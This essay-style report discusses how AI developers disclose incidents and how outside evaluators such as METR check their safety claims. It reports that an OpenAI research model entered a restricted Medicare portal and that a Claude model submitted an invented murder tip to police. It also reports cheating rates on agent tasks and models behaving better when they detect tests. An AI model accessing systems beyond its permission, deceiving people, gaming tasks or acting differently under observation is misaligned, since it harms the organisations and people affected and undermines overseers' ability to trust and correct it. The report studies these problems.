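In June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

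The Philadelphia case began with a test in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Anthropic had told it not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. On a police website about unsolved murders, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page did not describe a perpetrator.

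| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 18 June | 18 July |
| The developer finds it | Mid-August, about eight weeks later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| The developer tells the organisation affected | 10 September, about four weeks later | 7 October, nine days later |
| The public learns of it | By 24 September, from the Australian government | 9 October, from the police and Anthropic |
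| **From event to notice** | **84 days** | **81 days** |

The Medicare dates come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The Philadelphia discovery date comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the notice date comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

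The two delays were almost equally long, but they happened at different stages. Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of the 81 days. Better monitoring could have saved those days, while a stricter reporting deadline could have saved nine at most. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". OpenAI was also unaware of the breach for most of the 84 days, but it then waited about four weeks to tell the Australian government. It says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

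OpenAI notified Australia before its targets existed. The four weeks were about 19 business days, well over the target of 12 for a case that needs a minor investigation. But a breach of another country's government systems would almost certainly go on the slowest track, so OpenAI could handle such a breach the same way today without missing either target.

Anthropic published its report nine business days after finding the tip. That would miss OpenAI's shorter target and meet the longer one, though neither target binds Anthropic.

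No legal deadline clearly applied to either case. The EU code would have given OpenAI five days from mid-August to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is unclear whether the code covers a research model's intrusion into an Australian system. Even if it does, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, not to the Australian government. California's 15-day deadline covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that either case qualified. The White House made its demand only after both companies had notified the affected organisations.

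Australia's data breach scheme requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach. Here that was Services Australia, which runs Medicare and has often been slow to report. An audit quoted in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that 117 of its 165 breach notices (71%) reached the regulator at least 50 days after the agency learned of the breach. OpenAI was faster once it knew about the intrusion, though this is a very low standard.

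Some of the delay in Australia came after OpenAI had sent its notice. The company wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and someone read the email on 11 September. Services Australia told the national cybersecurity agency four days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also point to delays in Canberra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month, but Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

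Without the notice, the Philadelphia police would probably never have found the false tip. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This kept the tip from misleading an investigation, but it also meant that nobody outside Anthropic was likely to report it.

### Reports on misuse by customers

Developers also report on people who use their models to commit fraud, hack or spread propaganda. Anthropic calls its accounts of such cases threat intelligence reports and released one in September 2026. Unlike accounts of a model's own misconduct, these reports can warn possible victims about a criminal's methods and help other developers recognise the same people.

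A developer can notify the people who most need to know about an incident before it informs the public, as Anthropic did with the cyber espionage campaign recorded in the AI Agent Index's entry for Claude Code. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over about ten days it banned the accounts involved, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. It published its account in November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

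Misuse reports are also easier for a company to publish, because the wrongdoer is someone else and the company can present itself as having caught them. The reports cover only the misuse that the developer detected on its own services. A developer can't monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, so it may have little to report even if criminals use the model heavily.

### Why a higher count may not mean more harm

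The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. This is an increase of 55%. But the number of recorded incidents depends on both how many happen and what share of them gets into the database:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share recorded

The count could have risen from 233 to 362 because there were 55% more incidents and the same share was recorded, or because a larger share was recorded, and the two totals alone can't show which happened. For example, if 1,000 incidents happened in each year, the count would rise by this much if the share recorded went from 23.3% to 36.2%. People also used AI more in 2025, so the number of incidents could have grown while the risk in each use fell.

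New disclosure policies can quickly change the share of incidents that get recorded. If the database gave each of OpenAI's 19 cases a separate entry, they would equal about 5% of its total for 2025. Most readers would see a rise in incidents, although the main change would be that one company had started publishing them. Putting all 19 cases in a single entry would make the recorded rise much smaller.

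Trends are easier to interpret when the search method stays the same. A developer could run the same search on a random sample of its records every quarter and publish the sample size and the number of incidents. Anthropic gave the number of transcripts in its September search, so readers know how widely it looked. But they can't calculate a general failure rate from the four cases it found, because in many of the transcripts searched, the model had no access to anyone else's systems.

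### Whether candid companies look worse

A company that publishes 19 incidents will attract headlines about rogue agents, while a competitor with the same problems can avoid that coverage by saying nothing. Buyers who compare the two records may choose the competitor. Anthropic's October disclosure also drew a public rebuke from the White House, and other companies may have concluded that it is safer not to search too thoroughly for incidents.

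However, much of the criticism in 2026 was about lateness. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman he was disappointed with OpenAI's slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that US authorities also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip. Silence didn't protect OpenAI over the wiki either, because the posts were on a public website. The penalty for candour is a more serious problem for incidents that outsiders can't discover.

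One remedy is to require every developer to report the same things, so that a company can't gain by staying silent. Bommasani and colleagues proposed combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. OpenAI wants to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective disclosure criteria. Common criteria would help readers compare companies, but a company that hardly monitors its models could meet them and still have almost nothing to report.

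Another approach is to reduce the penalties for those who report their own mistakes. In US aviation, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar scheme for AI could encourage developers to report near misses. It would need to exclude serious harm and deliberate concealment, and developers would still need to tell affected organisations about an incident directly.

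The EU code requires signatories to look for serious incidents involving their models. They must monitor news reports, research and incident databases, and give users and others a clear way to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Developers have less to gain from ignoring their own records if they have to investigate what outsiders find. After first reporting an incident to the authorities, signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

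## Outside checks on what developers report

Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident only because staff were gathering evidence for the evaluator METR. Outsiders can therefore improve a developer's reporting just by asking for records. How much they can find out for themselves depends on what the developer lets them see.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the checker needs | What a checker can find | What a checker will probably miss |
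|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the published argument | The document | Weak evidence, gaps in reasoning, vague thresholds | False figures, and results the developer left out |
| Rerunning tests on the public model | An ordinary account | Scores that don't hold up, differences between companies | Problems with unreleased models, and the reason a score is wrong |
| Testing before release | Early access to the model | Dangers the developer missed, while it can still act on them | Later changes to the model, and abilities beyond the hardest test |
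| Reviewing internal data | Records, staff and unreleased models | Selective reporting, and claims that don't fit the company's own figures | Anything staff never recorded or keep back |

Suppose Larkfield, the invented maker of an AI travel agent, ran its test with 500 web pages three times. The agent made 9, 17 and 19 unauthorised payments, and Larkfield published only the 9. Readers of the system card could complain that it doesn't give the number of runs, but they couldn't know that 9 was the lowest of three results. Someone who repeated the test on the public product would probably get a higher number, but the difference could be due to chance. A tester with early access would face the same uncertainty, but could run the test before any traveller lost money. Only a reviewer with Larkfield's records could see all three runs.

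Outside reviewers can still find serious weaknesses in a developer's argument just by rereading it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey of how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

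METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Someone with only the published summary would have had little chance of spotting this, but METR had the report and non-public material.

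Testers with early access may lack tests hard enough to find a strong model's limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. It still judged, partly from a small amount of extra information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

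METR has tried to make this reliance on the developer more systematic. When it tested GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A checklist makes it harder for a company to be vague, but METR still had to trust any answers it could not check against OpenAI's records.

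### One test for every company

Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's safety tests, since only one of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index released the code and prompts for its risk tests. But outsiders can write their own test and run it on every company's public models. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agents cheated on a task.

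| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures are much easier to compare than rates from different companies' system cards because one tester used the same scenarios for every model. Small differences can still mislead. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Grok 4.7, by contrast, must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios.

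Google's two models have very different scores, which is a good reason not to judge one model by the score of another from the same developer. Cheating is also only one kind of misconduct, so a model that rarely cheats could still give dangerous medical advice.

Independent tests, like a developer's own, can understate misconduct if a model detects signs of a test and behaves better than usual. METR raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by PulseAugur.

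### How METR measured the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's most ambitious check concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. When models improve faster, a company has less time to understand each one before the next arrives, and Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for this acceleration.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers interviewed staff about 15 times and studied data on headcount, AI use, computing power and benchmark scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR as also listing metrics from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave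 it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

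Mowshowitz says that adding the most recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also says that the public models alone could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Outsiders who reran benchmarks on public models would have had a weaker case for acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public evidence doesn't show which is right, so the doubling is better established for Anthropic's own scores than for AI in general.

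METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if Anthropic is working at twice its old pace, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain too.

News coverage dropped some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported in its opening summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not limit the claim there to well-specified tasks. These tasks have a clear goal that someone can score, and a model can improve at them faster than at open-ended work.

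### What the August risk report left out

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

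METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best guess, so the company did not knowingly publish a false figure. But a reader would reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean the threshold was some way off.

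In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have learned this from the public report, because the important doubt appeared only in the private one.

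Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

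Anthropic had written in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows either basis, so the company and its critics agree that it has met the threshold, but they disagree about whether it had already done so in the summer.

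### The redacted evidence

METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

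The public can examine the benchmark estimate of 1.9, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted most of the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders can try to check whether the conclusion is plausible. Cotra reasons that research depends on computing power as well as people, so AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. In a simple model that gives the two inputs similar weight and allows for new ideas getting harder to find, the required speed-up is around tenfold. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but the first depends heavily on the model's assumptions and the second is the sort of self-report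 that METR criticised in May.

Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy because disclosure could lead competitors to speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

Elected officials have not seen the evidence either. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, and White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Competition is a weaker reason for withholding the information from a committee, which doesn't train AI models, although a committee could leak it. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

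A report can be redacted without losing its main evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents operating beyond their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it explicitly said so. Assessing this risk may have required less detail about how the companies build their models.

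A developer can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything, so a count of redactions would miss the omission. Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence that it only summarised, and METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was impressed by how much unflattering information the August report contained, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

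### Who pays and who approves publication

METR is funded by donations and says it discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove. AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Although it can turn down a company's money, it needs the company's cooperation to do this kind of work.

Other evaluators are paid by the developers they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Companies in many industries pay their own auditors, but those auditors usually follow standards set by someone else. Stanciuc points out that no such standards exist yet for evaluating AI developers.

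The developer's control over the text varies even among METR's reviews of one company.

| Work | Anthropic's power over the text | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release summary for Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section of the risk report, October 2026 | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, and only minor changes after feedback |
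| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | A majority of the most informative evidence redacted |
| Terms announced on 15 October 2026 | No veto, and redaction only in narrow categories | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic didn't use its veto, which is reassuring about that review. But readers never learn about a review that a company vetoes unless the contract lets the evaluator disclose the veto.

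The newer terms are clearly better for readers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its employees. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic may redact information such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture.

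The November assessment came out three weeks after this announcement, but METR describes a broader right to redact anything non-public. The work began in August, so it may have been done under older terms. The practical difference could be small if the narrow categories cover information useful to competitors, and later reviews will show whether they do.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges thinks METR would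 have to step aside if the rules for accountants applied.

The November findings answer part of this criticism. METR publicly contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's August report, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming its own view. The objection about staffing is harder to answer, since two and a half people for 11 weeks is about half a year of one person's work. However candid METR is, Anthropic can still withdraw its access. SB 53 also gives California's officials no routine power to inspect the tests.

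### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers of internal data also depend on staff willing to speak to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three fired safety researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with it. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

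The public record doesn't show who is right. A company can work with outside evaluators and still have legitimate rules about what staff may send them. An employee may also break those rules with good intentions. Deciding whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly would require the messages, the policies and evidence of how it treated similar cases.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on the answer. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed may say as little as possible, and the evaluator may never know what it missed. Anthropic's October terms address this by encouraging staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

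SB 53's whistleblower protections offer limited help, because the law's list of people staff can report to does not include private evaluators such as METR.

### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Most outside researchers have no agreement with a developer and test its public products through ordinary accounts. Trying to provoke harmful output often breaks the terms of service, so the developer can suspend the account or threaten to sue. The developer can also decide which researchers get special access, and may prefer those it expects to be less critical.

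Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical protection for good-faith research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue over research that follows rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, because legal protection alone doesn't let researchers test a product once their accounts are closed. An independent party could help decide who qualifies for the technical protection.

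Researchers have some legal protection in the US. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and this policy less clearly covers studies of bias or emotional dependence than studies of hacking. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from a copyright rule for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mainly from platforms' control over access rather than from the rule.

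The EU's code of practice goes further for some evaluators. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing it and publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing users' data and following the company's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. The promise binds only signatories and protects only the evaluators they admit, so someone testing a companion app from a personal account may still have to rely on the company's goodwill.
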